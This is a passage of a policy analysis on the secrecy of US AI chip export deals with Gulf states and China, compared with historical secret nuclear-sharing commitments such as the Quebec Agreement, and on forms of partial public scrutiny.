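Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) describes the Emirati approval as conditional on "rigorous security assurances" and a "gold standard" system for controlling the technology, under joint oversight. The two governments have not published the full assurances, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach or how the United States would respond.

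Outsiders learned of the first delivery when the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced it at a conference in Washington on 8 May 2026. He said more chips were on the way, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026), but he gave no quantity.

In July the Commerce Department published the terms in a rule, which made them much clearer. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), the rule moved the Emirates into a group of close allies and let two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. Eight American companies got similar freedom for their data centres in the Emirates. The department also said it intended to "favorably review" applications from MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. After the April deadline, G42 and Core42 must apply for permission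 unless they have become American companies. The rule does not specify what that involves.

The July rule named the companies that would benefit, whereas the January 2025 rule defined categories and assigned countries to them. The text of the July rule therefore doesn't show Saudi Arabia how to get the same treatment. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by the Russian technology site ServerNews, reported that the permission came after the Emirates had helped the American military campaign in the Middle East. That help has little to do with whether the chips are secure, though it may be a good reason to reward an ally.

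On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced approval for 300,000 chips for Qatar, more than eight times what Saudi Arabia had received a year earlier. Up to 200,000 will go into American-owned data centres in Qatar and the rest to the state's AI company. The announcement shows that the department can publish the main terms of a Gulf deal on the day it approves one. But anyone judging from the 2025 approvals would have guessed a far lower number.

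### Emirati money and the president's family

While the two governments were negotiating over chips, Emirati investors were putting money into World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family helped found. According to ServerNews, citing the Wall Street Journal, a buyer linked to the Emirates paid $500 million for 49% of the company, and Trump made $263 million from the sale of a stake. The Journal, which first reported the purchase early in 2026, said that the parties signed the deal days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and that the money came from a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser, who also chairs G42. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange.

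World Liberty and the White House deny that the investment influenced policy. Trump has said that he didn't know about it and that his sons handle the business.

The public record shows that the payment and the chip approvals both happened, and that a man with an interest in the approvals backed the payment, but not that any official approved chips because of the money. Other explanations are plausible, because the administration wanted American chips in as many foreign data centres as possible and wanted Emirati investment and military help. The Emirates got no more chips than Saudi Arabia in November 2025, but this is weak evidence that the payment had no effect, because Saudi companies also have business ties to the Trump family.

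Publishing the chip agreement would have made the suspicion of corruption easier to test, because officials would have had to explain any departure from the published terms. Without such terms, outsiders cannot tell a corrupt approval from an honest one, and neither honest officials nor the Emirates can clear themselves by showing that the deal met a standard. Publication would not have revealed the stake in World Liberty, however, which only disclosure of the president's family finances could do.

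### The H20 and H200 decisions

The China sales began with the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked unlicensed sales of it. Three months later it told Nvidia and its rival AMD that it would approve licences for the H20 and a similar AMD chip. Officials had insisted throughout their trade talks with China that the H20 was not up for discussion. Hawkins (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then described the restriction as "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". China had agreed to sell more of the rare-earth minerals that American manufacturers need.

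In August the White House announced that the two companies could sell the chips if they gave the government 15% of the revenue. This gave the government a financial interest in approving exports that its officials were supposed to judge on security grounds. The government seems to have earned little from the arrangement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025), a senator said in December that Nvidia was not selling chips in China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Chinese buyers would not accept degraded chips. Huang was in Washington that day to meet Trump and to speak privately with the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. The committee's Democrats, who were not invited, asked for public testimony instead.

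Within a week Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much better chip, the H200, to "approved customers" in China, with 25% going to the government. He argued that the sales would keep American firms ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales* in Virginia Business.

A rule published in January 2026 then replaced the department's presumption of refusing such licences with a review of each case (Baker McKenzie, 2026). According to the department's summary, quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), an applicant had to show that the sale would not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. Washington Examiner's *White House approves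 Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* adds that exports to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold in the United States. Outsiders could read these conditions but could not find out who had applied or who had met them.

Congress was slow to get information about chip sales to China. In February a Commerce Department official told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, acknowledged that "a small quantity of chips" had gone to China and Hong Kong. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a critical brief from a Washington think tank, notes that he gave no number. He said buyers had to accept inspections but did not say whether any had taken place.

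On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records. By 11 May the department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips in 21 applications, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). Nearly a third of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, including Tencent and Alibaba. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had shipped by May. Kessler's answer in July was therefore consistent with the records, but it gave no indication of how much he had approved.

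Nvidia responded that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

The release depended on the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, who invoked an unusual power, the national-interest exception to the export control law's confidentiality clause. There was a precedent from 2021, when the committee's senior Republican, Michael McCaul, published data on licences worth more than $100 billion for suppliers of two blacklisted Chinese companies. According to Asia Times' *Huawei, SMIC suppliers net billions in US tech licenses* (2021), the Commerce Department complained that an "arbitrary snapshot" would politicise licensing and that companies use only about half of their licences. The 2026 figures can mislead in the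 same way, since a headline about nearly 900,000 chips easily suggests that China received them. But this is a better reason to publish shipments alongside approvals than to withhold both.

Outsiders can investigate a buyer only if they know its name, even when the check is as quick as visiting an address. Mast said that two companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, were fronts for smuggling, and Freedom Bunker reports that New York Times journalists found empty offices at both companies' addresses.

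### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

Chips can also reach China without a licence. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into the country. He blamed "our customers' customers' customer" and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything or broken export law, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

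Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put it on a no-sale list in June 2025 after inspections of its shipments were blocked. Huang said he had learned of this only later and that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. He had also had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He testified that he did not believe she was a spy and had never given her sensitive information. The Chinese government has called the allegation unfounded.

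The government's conduct is more relevant here than Huang's. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, after the affair had become a public scandal.

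American officials may have conflicts of interest as well. Huang testified that he had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick affected his decisions. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick does not appear on 17 December, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. None of this shows that the gift or the holdings changed a licensing decision. The investigations could establish whether they did, but they began after the Commerce Department had approved the H200 sales.

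Two House committees had already questioned Huang and Teter in private that week. Members told reporters afterwards that the two men had contradicted each other (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). Private questioning can evidently work when legislators are free to disclose what they heard.

### How the rule and the deals compare

The answers to the four questions differ more than a simple contrast between "public" and "private" would suggest:

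| Process | Identify the terms? | Spot a conflict of interest? | Predict the next decision? | Check delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Yes | Fairly easily, as a departure from the tiers | Yes, until May 2025 | Unknown, because enforcement never began |
| Emirati and Saudi deals, 2025 | Only in outline | Only through leaks | No | Only from officials' statements |
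| Emirati rule, July 2026 | Yes, with one crucial phrase undefined | Partly, since it names the beneficiaries | For named companies, until April 2027 | No public count |
| H20 arrangement, 2025 | Only in outline | The government's own share was public | No | Hardly |
| H200 sales, from December 2025 | Conditions, but not buyers | Only through leaks and Congress | Poorly | Partly, after Congress released records |

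Publishing terms after a private bargain clearly helps outsiders, who learned things from the Emirati and H200 rules that a private agreement would not have revealed. But the rules did little to help them predict decisions, because officials still made the decisive judgements about which ally deserved a reward and which Chinese company counted as safe. The Diffusion Rule made decisions easier to predict because it applied one set of tiers to everybody.

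None of the processes did well at checking what happened to the chips after approval. A published cap would not have detected chips being removed from an approved data centre, and the H200 rule relied on promises by the Chinese buyers. Outsiders need shipment figures and somebody with the right to inspect, however the decision is made.

Defenders of private deals have three main arguments, of which speed is the weakest. The American government can issue export rules without consulting the public first, so it can publish one about as fast as it can write a letter. BIS released its rule on renting computing power on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later, with comments to follow. The rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that gives China-based companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100 or H200 chips according to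 The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot AI soon cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports.

A better argument is that a deal can be tailored to its recipient. The Diffusion Rule put Switzerland and Saudi Arabia in the same tier, although they posed quite different risks. A negotiated agreement can require that two-thirds of a country's chips stay in American-owned buildings, or that a particular company cut its ties to China. This justifies negotiating with each country separately, but it doesn't justify hiding the agreed terms, except for security details that would help a thief.

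A stronger argument for confidentiality is that it preserves leverage. Bessent could trade the H20 for rare earths because his government was free to lift the restriction. A firm public commitment to fixed criteria would have ruled out that trade. Officials also have good reason not to disclose what they would accept while talks are under way. But export controls lose some credibility as security measures when governments trade them for concessions. China learned that withholding minerals could loosen American controls, and allies that Washington had asked to forgo sales to China on security grounds could see that it was making exceptions for itself.

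The public rule's main weakness was that it lasted only four months. Publicity contributed by making the ranking visible to the countries that resented it, but timing probably mattered more. The Biden administration issued the rule a week before leaving office, and the Trump administration disliked both the policy and its form. Trump could have abandoned an unpublished arrangement just as easily, and with less explanation. Publication did let companies and foreign governments know exactly which policy the new administration was abandoning.

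### Bills to give Congress a say

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump's H200 announcement. It borrowed from the procedure for arms sales. Under the original bill, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing exports of chips at least as capable as the H20 to China and other adversaries, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval*, 2025; Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026).

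Mast also tried to stop the executive from redefining which countries count as allies. An amendment he drafted in June 2026, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), defines an "allied country" by the department's list as it stood on 1 January. The Emirates joined the relevant group in July, so they would not have qualified.

Supporters of tighter control think the department gives too much weight to sales. According to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026), Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the House committee that H200 exports would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the department had conducted any serious security review before approving the chips. Opponents answer that Chinese companies will buy or build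 other chips if they can't get American ones. Huang has long argued that restrictions have not slowed China down. The department's 2021 complaint also applies here, because members of Congress might vote on a licence based on how a company's name would sound in a campaign advertisement.

A 30-day wait would matter little for chips that take months to deliver, and a committee could read 21 approved applications in about five months. But the president could veto a resolution, as with arms sales, so Congress would rarely block an export. The main benefit would be that legislators learned the buyers and quantities before the chips left. The public learned these details for the H200 six months after the approvals.

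The prospects for legislation have improved quickly. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, kept the annual defence act from including a related bill that would have given American customers first claim on AI chips. But according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the leaders of both houses agreed in early December 2026 to include three chip bills in the next defence act, and the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last necessary approval just before Huang's hearing. Congress still has to pass the package. One of the three bills, the Match Act, concerns allied companies that sell chipmaking equipment to China.

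The Overwatch Act has changed. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China. Lau and colleagues describe a revised draft with a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. It is unclear whether the bill still includes the 30-day review. If Congress enacts only a ban, a clear public rule will cover the best chips, but the department could keep licensing H200s confidentially, case by case.

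The remaining bill, the Chip Security Act, would direct the department to require a tracking mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can report the location of its processors. The American government could use the reports in audits, but the public would see them only if someone like Mast released them.

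## The durability of secret commitments

The AI Diffusion Rule was public and lasted four months, so publishing a commitment does not guarantee that it will last. A state that depends on foreign AI models might prefer a private promise from the producing state's leader, if private promises last longer.

Secrecy makes a promise harder for its opponents to end, because legislators can't vote to cancel an arrangement they have never heard of and political rivals can't campaign against it. But the people who would have to carry out the promise may not know about it either. A new president may break it unknowingly, and a legislature may pass a law that makes it impossible to keep. Breaking a secret promise also damages a state's reputation less than breaking a public one, because only the partner knows about it, and the partner may have its own reasons to keep quiet.

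Which of these effects is stronger should depend on how long the promise has to last. A promise to deliver something next month has to survive opposition for only a few weeks, while continuing access has to be maintained through elections, officials' retirements and the loss of files.

### The Quebec Agreement

The best-documented example is the American promise to share atomic energy with Britain. In August 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, met in Quebec and signed an agreement to build the atomic bomb together. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling anyone else about it. Roosevelt also gained the right to set the terms on which Britain would share in any commercial benefits after the war.

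Congress did not know that the agreement existed, and most British ministers knew little more. Churchill's telegram about it was addressed to the War Cabinet, but an official crossed out the code name "Tube Alloys" in red ink. According to a later parliamentary exchange recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 13 April 1954 vol 526 cc960-4* (1954), ministers heard that there was an agreement but not what it contained. A Soviet agent in Britain reported details to Moscow about two weeks after the signing, more than three and a half years before anyone told Congress.

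Secret promises can also contradict one another without the people affected knowing. Britain had separately agreed to share nuclear information with France after the war, in return for the use of French patents. When the Americans found out in 1944, they objected that this violated the Quebec Agreement, and Britain broke its promise to France.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. The text in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) says that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". In the same memorandum they rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the project.

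Roosevelt died seven months later. Only two of his advisers had known about the memorandum, and one of them had a muddled memory of it. When a British representative brought it up in June 1945, the Americans could not find their copy, so the British sent a photocopy. Whoever filed the original apparently thought that tube alloys had something to do with ships, and it turned up many years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide.

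The Quebec Agreement worked while the war lasted. In July 1945 Britain gave the consent it required before the United States used the bomb against Japan. The American secretary of war had worried about the consent clause from the beginning, and Congress would probably never have accepted it, so secrecy seems to have made the agreement possible.

### How Britain lost American help

In November 1945 the new leaders, President Harry Truman and Prime Minister Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum with Canada calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. They soon disagreed about what this meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, describes how Attlee asked for information that would help Britain build its own plants. Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic science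 and that nobody had told him it was meant to cover more.

The American negotiators also pointed out that Article 102 of the UN Charter might oblige them to register any new agreement, which would make it public. The British suggested recording the cooperation in a committee's minutes instead, but the Americans thought they would have to report that too. The duty to register treaties therefore gave the Americans a reason to refuse, though it may have been partly an excuse, because they were also uneasy about plutonium plants in a country as exposed to attack as Britain.

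Meanwhile, Congress was writing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The Act strictly controlled atomic information and ended most technical cooperation with other countries, including Britain. McMahon and his colleagues wrote the Act without having seen the Quebec Agreement. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 05 April 1954 vol 526 cc36-153* (1954), Churchill showed McMahon the agreement in Washington in January 1952, and McMahon said there would have been no such Act if the senators had seen it.

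Churchill had an interest in repeating that remark. University of Toronto Libraries' *December 1953-January 1954* describes his plan for a history of the wartime cooperation that would persuade Congress to relax the Act. In public, McMahon confirmed that nobody had told his committee about the agreements, but he said only that Congress might now rethink the matter, which is a much weaker claim than that the Act would never have passed.

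Telling Congress might not have saved the promise. Truman's administration knew about the Quebec Agreement, yet it was already refusing to share plant designs in April 1946, before the Senate passed the bill. The arrest of a British physicist for spying had made sharing information with Britain politically damaging.

The strongest evidence is how the senators reacted when they learned of the agreement. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, describes how the secret came out. The 1946 Act had created a congressional committee on atomic energy, and the commissioners believed the law required them to tell it about their arrangements for buying uranium. On 5 May 1947 the committee learned that half the ore from the Belgian Congo, which American plants badly needed, was going to Britain. One senator was astonished to hear that the British knew how to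 make a bomb. A week later Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, told the committee that Roosevelt had promised not to use the bomb without British consent.

Two leading Republicans, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were outraged. Both wanted Britain to give up its share of the ore in return for financial help. In November the defence secretary, Forrestal, recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Vandenberg had warned he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the administration did not get what it wanted. The State Department preferred to keep aid and uranium formally separate because it feared that an outcry over such a trade could destroy both.

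If Congress had known about the Quebec Agreement in 1946, it would probably have forced a renegotiation rather than preserve its terms. Britain might still have done better than it did under the Act, because legislators would have had to decide openly whether to break an American promise that they in fact broke without knowing it existed.

The British government could not protest in public without revealing the secret agreement. When Churchill complained in 1954 that Attlee should have confronted the Americans with it, Attlee's former deputy Herbert Morrison asked whether Attlee was supposed to have broken faith and published it. Churchill had faced the same problem in 1951, when he was out of office and asked Truman for permission to publish the text. Truman refused. According to Nonproarchive's *Page 22 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), his reason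 was that the old agreement would mislead people unless the governments also disclosed their current arrangements. Churchill published it only in April 1954, with President Eisenhower's consent, after the opposition attacked him for not getting more information from Washington about American hydrogen bomb tests.

For nearly eight years, therefore, the United States faced almost no public consequences for abandoning the promise. By then even British officials were playing it down. MacArthur's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in late 1953 the British ambassador, Roger Makins, told an American diplomat that he personally thought the wartime agreements were obviously meant only for the war. The Hyde Park memorandum, however, had provided for collaboration to continue after the war.

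### The agreements of 1948 and 1958

In January 1948, Britain, the United States and Canada replaced the Quebec Agreement with an informal arrangement called the modus vivendi. Britain gave up its veto over the bomb. The United States got all the Congo's uranium for the next two years and access to much of the British stockpile of about 3,200 tons. In return, Britain received information in nine limited fields. Lovett, the American negotiator, wrote in remarks prepared for the congressional committee that "We stand to learn more than we give" (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948).

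The public did not see this arrangement either, and Lovett preferred not to give the committee members their own copies. But he had consulted the committee before the talks, and he contrasted the result with the "mysterious under-cover arrangements" of the war. The modus vivendi still governed the relationship almost six years later, when Arneson described it. This suggests that a commitment can last without being public if the people with the power to break it have accepted it. This one was also easy to keep, since it promised cooperation only as far as each country's laws allowed.

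Britain meanwhile built its own bomb. The loss of American help made the British programme slower and more expensive but did not cause it, since Britain had announced plans for plutonium reactors before the 1946 Act passed. Makins had told Acheson in 1947 that American data would save time, money and effort but were not indispensable. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a successful thermonuclear design in November 1957.

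In July 1958, after Congress changed the law to permit it, the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, under which they still exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. The text is public, but the details of the exchanges are classified. The governments repeatedly renewed the part covering transfers of materials and equipment, including for ten years in 2014, and in 2024 they agreed to remove its expiry date. The agreement has remained in force through every change of president and prime minister since 1958.

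Publication may be only part of the reason the 1958 agreement lasted better than the 1943 one. A published treaty can't get lost in a naval aide's papers, and each renewal reminded a new generation of officials and legislators that it existed. But by 1958 Britain had also become a thermonuclear power, so the United States had more to gain from an exchange and fewer secrets to lose. The Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite in October 1957 had also made Washington keener on pooling allied science. A secret agreement between the same two countries in 1958 might also have lasted quite well, as long as Congress had changed the law.

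### Secret transfers that succeeded

Another American nuclear commitment lasted despite being secret. In the early 1970s the Nixon administration began helping France to improve its nuclear weapons and missiles. To avoid breaking American law, scientists used what they called "negative guidance", in which French experts described their plans and the Americans indicated whether the French were on the wrong track. The help continued under later presidents of both parties, and the public learned of it only in 1989, when the political scientist Richard Ullman described it in a magazine article.

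Several differences from the British case may explain why the French one lasted. Successive administrations knew about it and wanted it to continue, it needed only a small group of specialists, and no new law blocked their work. Congress might well have stopped it if legislators had learned of it early, so secrecy probably protected the commitment in this case.

France secretly built a reactor and a plutonium plant for Israel at Dimona, supplied a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend its nuclear tests. In 1960 Charles de Gaulle, who had come to power after France made the original commitments, tried to end the government's part in the project. By then the project was too advanced for him to undo easily. The two countries compromised, and French companies finished the work.

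Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, collected data on "sensitive nuclear assistance", which includes help with weapon designs and with making the material for a bomb. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and he counts three of them, Israel, China and Pakistan, as having received such help. The American help to France falls outside this count, because France already had the bomb. His main cases form a chain in which some recipients later became suppliers:

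| Supplier | Recipient | Period | What the supplier gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | China | 1958–60 | Key parts for uranium and plutonium plants, and training | Bomb test in 1964 |
| France | Israel | About 1958–65 | Reactor, plutonium plant, weapon design and training | First weapon by 1967 |
| China | Pakistan | 1981–86 | Highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design | First weapon around 1990; tests in 1998 |
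| Pakistan | Iran, Libya and North Korea | 1987–2002 | Sensitive materials and technology | North Korean test in 2006; Libya gave up its programme; Iran developed enrichment |

Kroenig finds that states receiving such help were more likely to get the bomb, even after he controlled for other influences, such as a country's industrial capacity and the threats it faced. Egypt, which asked the Soviet Union and China for help in the 1960s and got none, never got one. But with so few cases, it is hard to rule out that suppliers picked the recipients most likely to succeed.

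Most of these arrangements lasted only a few years, but that was long enough for the recipient to gain lasting knowledge. The Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb, broke the promise in 1959 and withdrew its experts the next year. China retained what it had learned and tested a bomb four years later. It did not reveal the broken promise until 1963, when its quarrel with Moscow was already public and it had little left to lose by disclosing it.

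Kroenig also notes that such help can advance a programme so fast that other states have little chance to stop it. The United States opposed an Israeli bomb, but by the time American intelligence recognised how far the programme had gone, Washington had few options left. Secrecy probably helped delay that recognition. A supplier's promise of equipment and know-how therefore has to stay secret and in force only until delivery.

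Exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories show how a quiet arrangement can fail when it becomes controversial. From 1994, scientists from the two countries worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear material and verifying disarmament. They mostly shared protocols and general techniques, not weapon designs. The exchanges ended in 1999, amid American allegations that China had stolen nuclear secrets. In May of that year, a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox published a report on the allegations, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

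The exchanges' low profile had probably helped them survive until then by giving politicians less reason to attack them. But when the accusations came, it also meant that few people outside the laboratories could explain why helping China guard its nuclear material was in America's interest. A similar exchange with Russia began in the same year and lasted until 2005. Relations with Russia were better for most of that time, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the low profile mattered.

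### Secret promises that nobody has discovered

Historians can study only the secret promises that have become public, and broken ones may become public more often because the injured side eventually complains. Suppose governments make 100 secret promises and keep 80 of them. If 60% of the broken promises and 10% of the kept ones become public, historians will know of 12 broken promises and 8 kept ones, and would wrongly conclude that most secret promises fail.

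Secret commitments can also look more durable than they are, because two governments may quietly let a promise lapse when neither wants to admit that it existed. Published agreements are not a representative sample either, because governments are probably more willing to publish commitments that are popular or easy to keep.

The documents can therefore show how secrecy led to failure in a particular case, but not how often secret commitments fail. In the case of the Quebec Agreement, it is well documented that the memorandum was lost and that senators legislated without knowing about the agreement, both as a direct result of secrecy.

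### Why dependent states build substitutes

A state that relies on another's technology can pay to reduce the damage from being cut off. A simple rule is that it should build its own version when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of being cut off, *L* is the loss if that happens and *C* is the cost of building.

Suppose a state would lose $40 billion if it were cut off and could build a substitute for $10 billion. Building is worthwhile if the state thinks the chance of being cut off is above 25%. If it puts the chance at 40%, its expected loss is $16 billion, so it builds.

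The producer then publishes an assurance that it will not withdraw access. If the assurance is genuine, the chance of a cut-off falls to 10% and the expected loss to $4 billion, so building no longer makes sense. If it is empty, the chance stays at 40%. The dependent state should therefore put the chance of a cut-off at 0.4 − 0.3*b*, where *b* is its confidence that the assurance is genuine. This falls below 25% only when *b* is above one half, so publishing the assurance has no effect by itself if the state doesn't believe it.

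Another disadvantage of a private assurance is that even if the leader who receives it believes it completely, the decision to build also depends on the legislators who approve the funding, the companies that invest and the leader's successors. Those who don't know about the assurance will keep using the 40% figure.

The state may also have a cheaper option. Suppose it can spend $3 billion to stockpile open-weight models that would halve its loss from a cut-off. It then does best to build a full substitute if the chance of a cut-off is above 35%, to stockpile if it is between 15% and 35%, and otherwise to rely on the producer. The state will decide not to build if it considers the producer's assurance just 17% likely to be genuine, but it will still stockpile unless its confidence exceeds 83%. A producer could therefore discourage new rivals fairly easily and still fail to stop its allies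 from preparing to do without it.

Europe's Galileo satellite system shows how hard it can be to change such calculations. In 1996 the United States promised civilian users around the world free access to GPS signals. It stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 and announced in 2007 that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade it in the same way. The European Union still approved Galileo's development in 2002, kept building it after the 2007 announcement and began initial services in 2016.

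One explanation is that European governments doubted that a published American policy would hold in a crisis, especially since the United States could still jam or deny the signal in a particular region. But Galileo also brought contracts for European companies and a signal for European governments' own use. In the invented example, $4 billion of such benefits would lower the net cost of a substitute to $6 billion, and building one would make sense if the chance of being cut off were above 15%. The United States has not cut Europe off from GPS, but that doesn't show that Galileo was a mistake, because protection against a cutoff can be worth its cost even if the cutoff never happens.

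AI is harder to replace. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and two countries hold about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. A substitute that looks affordable today may be far behind by the time it is ready. Dependent states therefore have more reason to seek guarantees of access, which Woodward and Rogoyski recommend alongside open-weight models and shared regional computing. The withdrawal of two models in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, but it made a cut-off seem more likely. A state that mainly fears short interruptions needs a good backup more than its own frontier model.

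### What carries over to AI

The Anglo-American exchange of information resembled served access, because either government could stop it at any time. A developer can now end access in hours, as Anthropic did. A secret promise of served access would therefore be reliable only if everyone who could end the access knew about the promise. The Commerce officials behind the June order did not have to consult the State Department. If American diplomats had privately promised an ally continued access, those officials could have broken the promise without knowing about it, much as the senators did in 1946.

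The ally would notice the loss at once but face Attlee's problem. To prove that Washington had broken its word, it would have to reveal the promise, perhaps while still asking Washington to restore access. Britain's decision to lobby in private over AISI's early access may have been sensible, but it also meant that excluding AISI carried little penalty.

Britain also had bargaining power in the 1940s, because it controlled uranium that the Americans needed. Few states that depend on AI have anything comparable. The Netherlands may be an exception, since the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. But even Britain gained little from its uranium in 1948, when it badly needed American aid.

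Model weights are more like the designs and equipment in Kroenig's cases. Once the recipient has a copy, a later government in the supplier state can't take it back, so the transfer no longer depends on the supplier keeping its promise. The recipient's promises then matter more, above all its promise not to pass the model on. China began giving Pakistan nuclear help about two decades after Soviet experts left China, using knowledge they had helped it develop. A state could copy model weights for a third country in an afternoon, although a model two decades old would be worth much less than a bomb design of the same age. If the original transfer was secret, the third country's neighbours would not know that the recipient had made a promise they should monitor.

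## Forms of public scrutiny that leave some things secret

The neighbours of a country that receives a model's weights would know what to watch for if they could read just one clause of the agreement, the one that forbids the recipient to pass the model on. Governments can publish that much and keep the rest secret in several ways, and the right one for a given transfer depends on what scrutiny is supposed to achieve.

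### What scrutiny achieves

Public scrutiny can reveal facts that officials missed, deter officials from serving their own interests, test their reasons, and win people's consent. Overseers with security clearances can do part of this work in private.

Cleared panels do worst at turning up missed facts, because officials can't always tell in advance who knows something useful. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, helped to organise the experts' letter against the June order on Anthropic's models. He said in an interview (Hendrix 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*) that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws but not uniquely good at it, and that its real strength was writing working exploits. The Commerce Department could have cleared a panel of people like Stamos and asked them. It would have been less likely to ask whether two companies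 in Nvidia's licence applications had anyone in their offices. Reporters found that out by going to the addresses.

An overseer with security clearance can deter self-dealing fairly well. The Center for American Progress points out that under unpublished rules a president could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. One opposition legislator with access to the list of partners could catch that. But the evidence of a favour is often not in the licensing file, as with the Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial, so the overseer also needs officials to disclose their finances.

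A critical reader is more important than a large audience for testing an official's reasons. *Secret Reason-Giving* (Deeks, 2019) notes that giving reasons in public can improve decisions, deter abuses and keep officials closer to the law. Giving them privately to a reader who knows the subject and is willing to object should bring many of the same benefits. An official who has to write down why one ally qualifies for a transfer and another doesn't may notice that the reasons are weak.

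No one else can consent on the public's behalf. People can agree to a rule for keeping secrets without seeing the secrets, which is Thompson's second-order publicity, but they have to know that there is something to agree to. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) distinguishes secrets partly by how many people know they exist. The classified threshold for covered models is a fairly shallow secret, because its existence is public and anyone can argue about it. The White House's request about AISI was much deeper until Politico reported it.

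### Ways to publish part of a transfer

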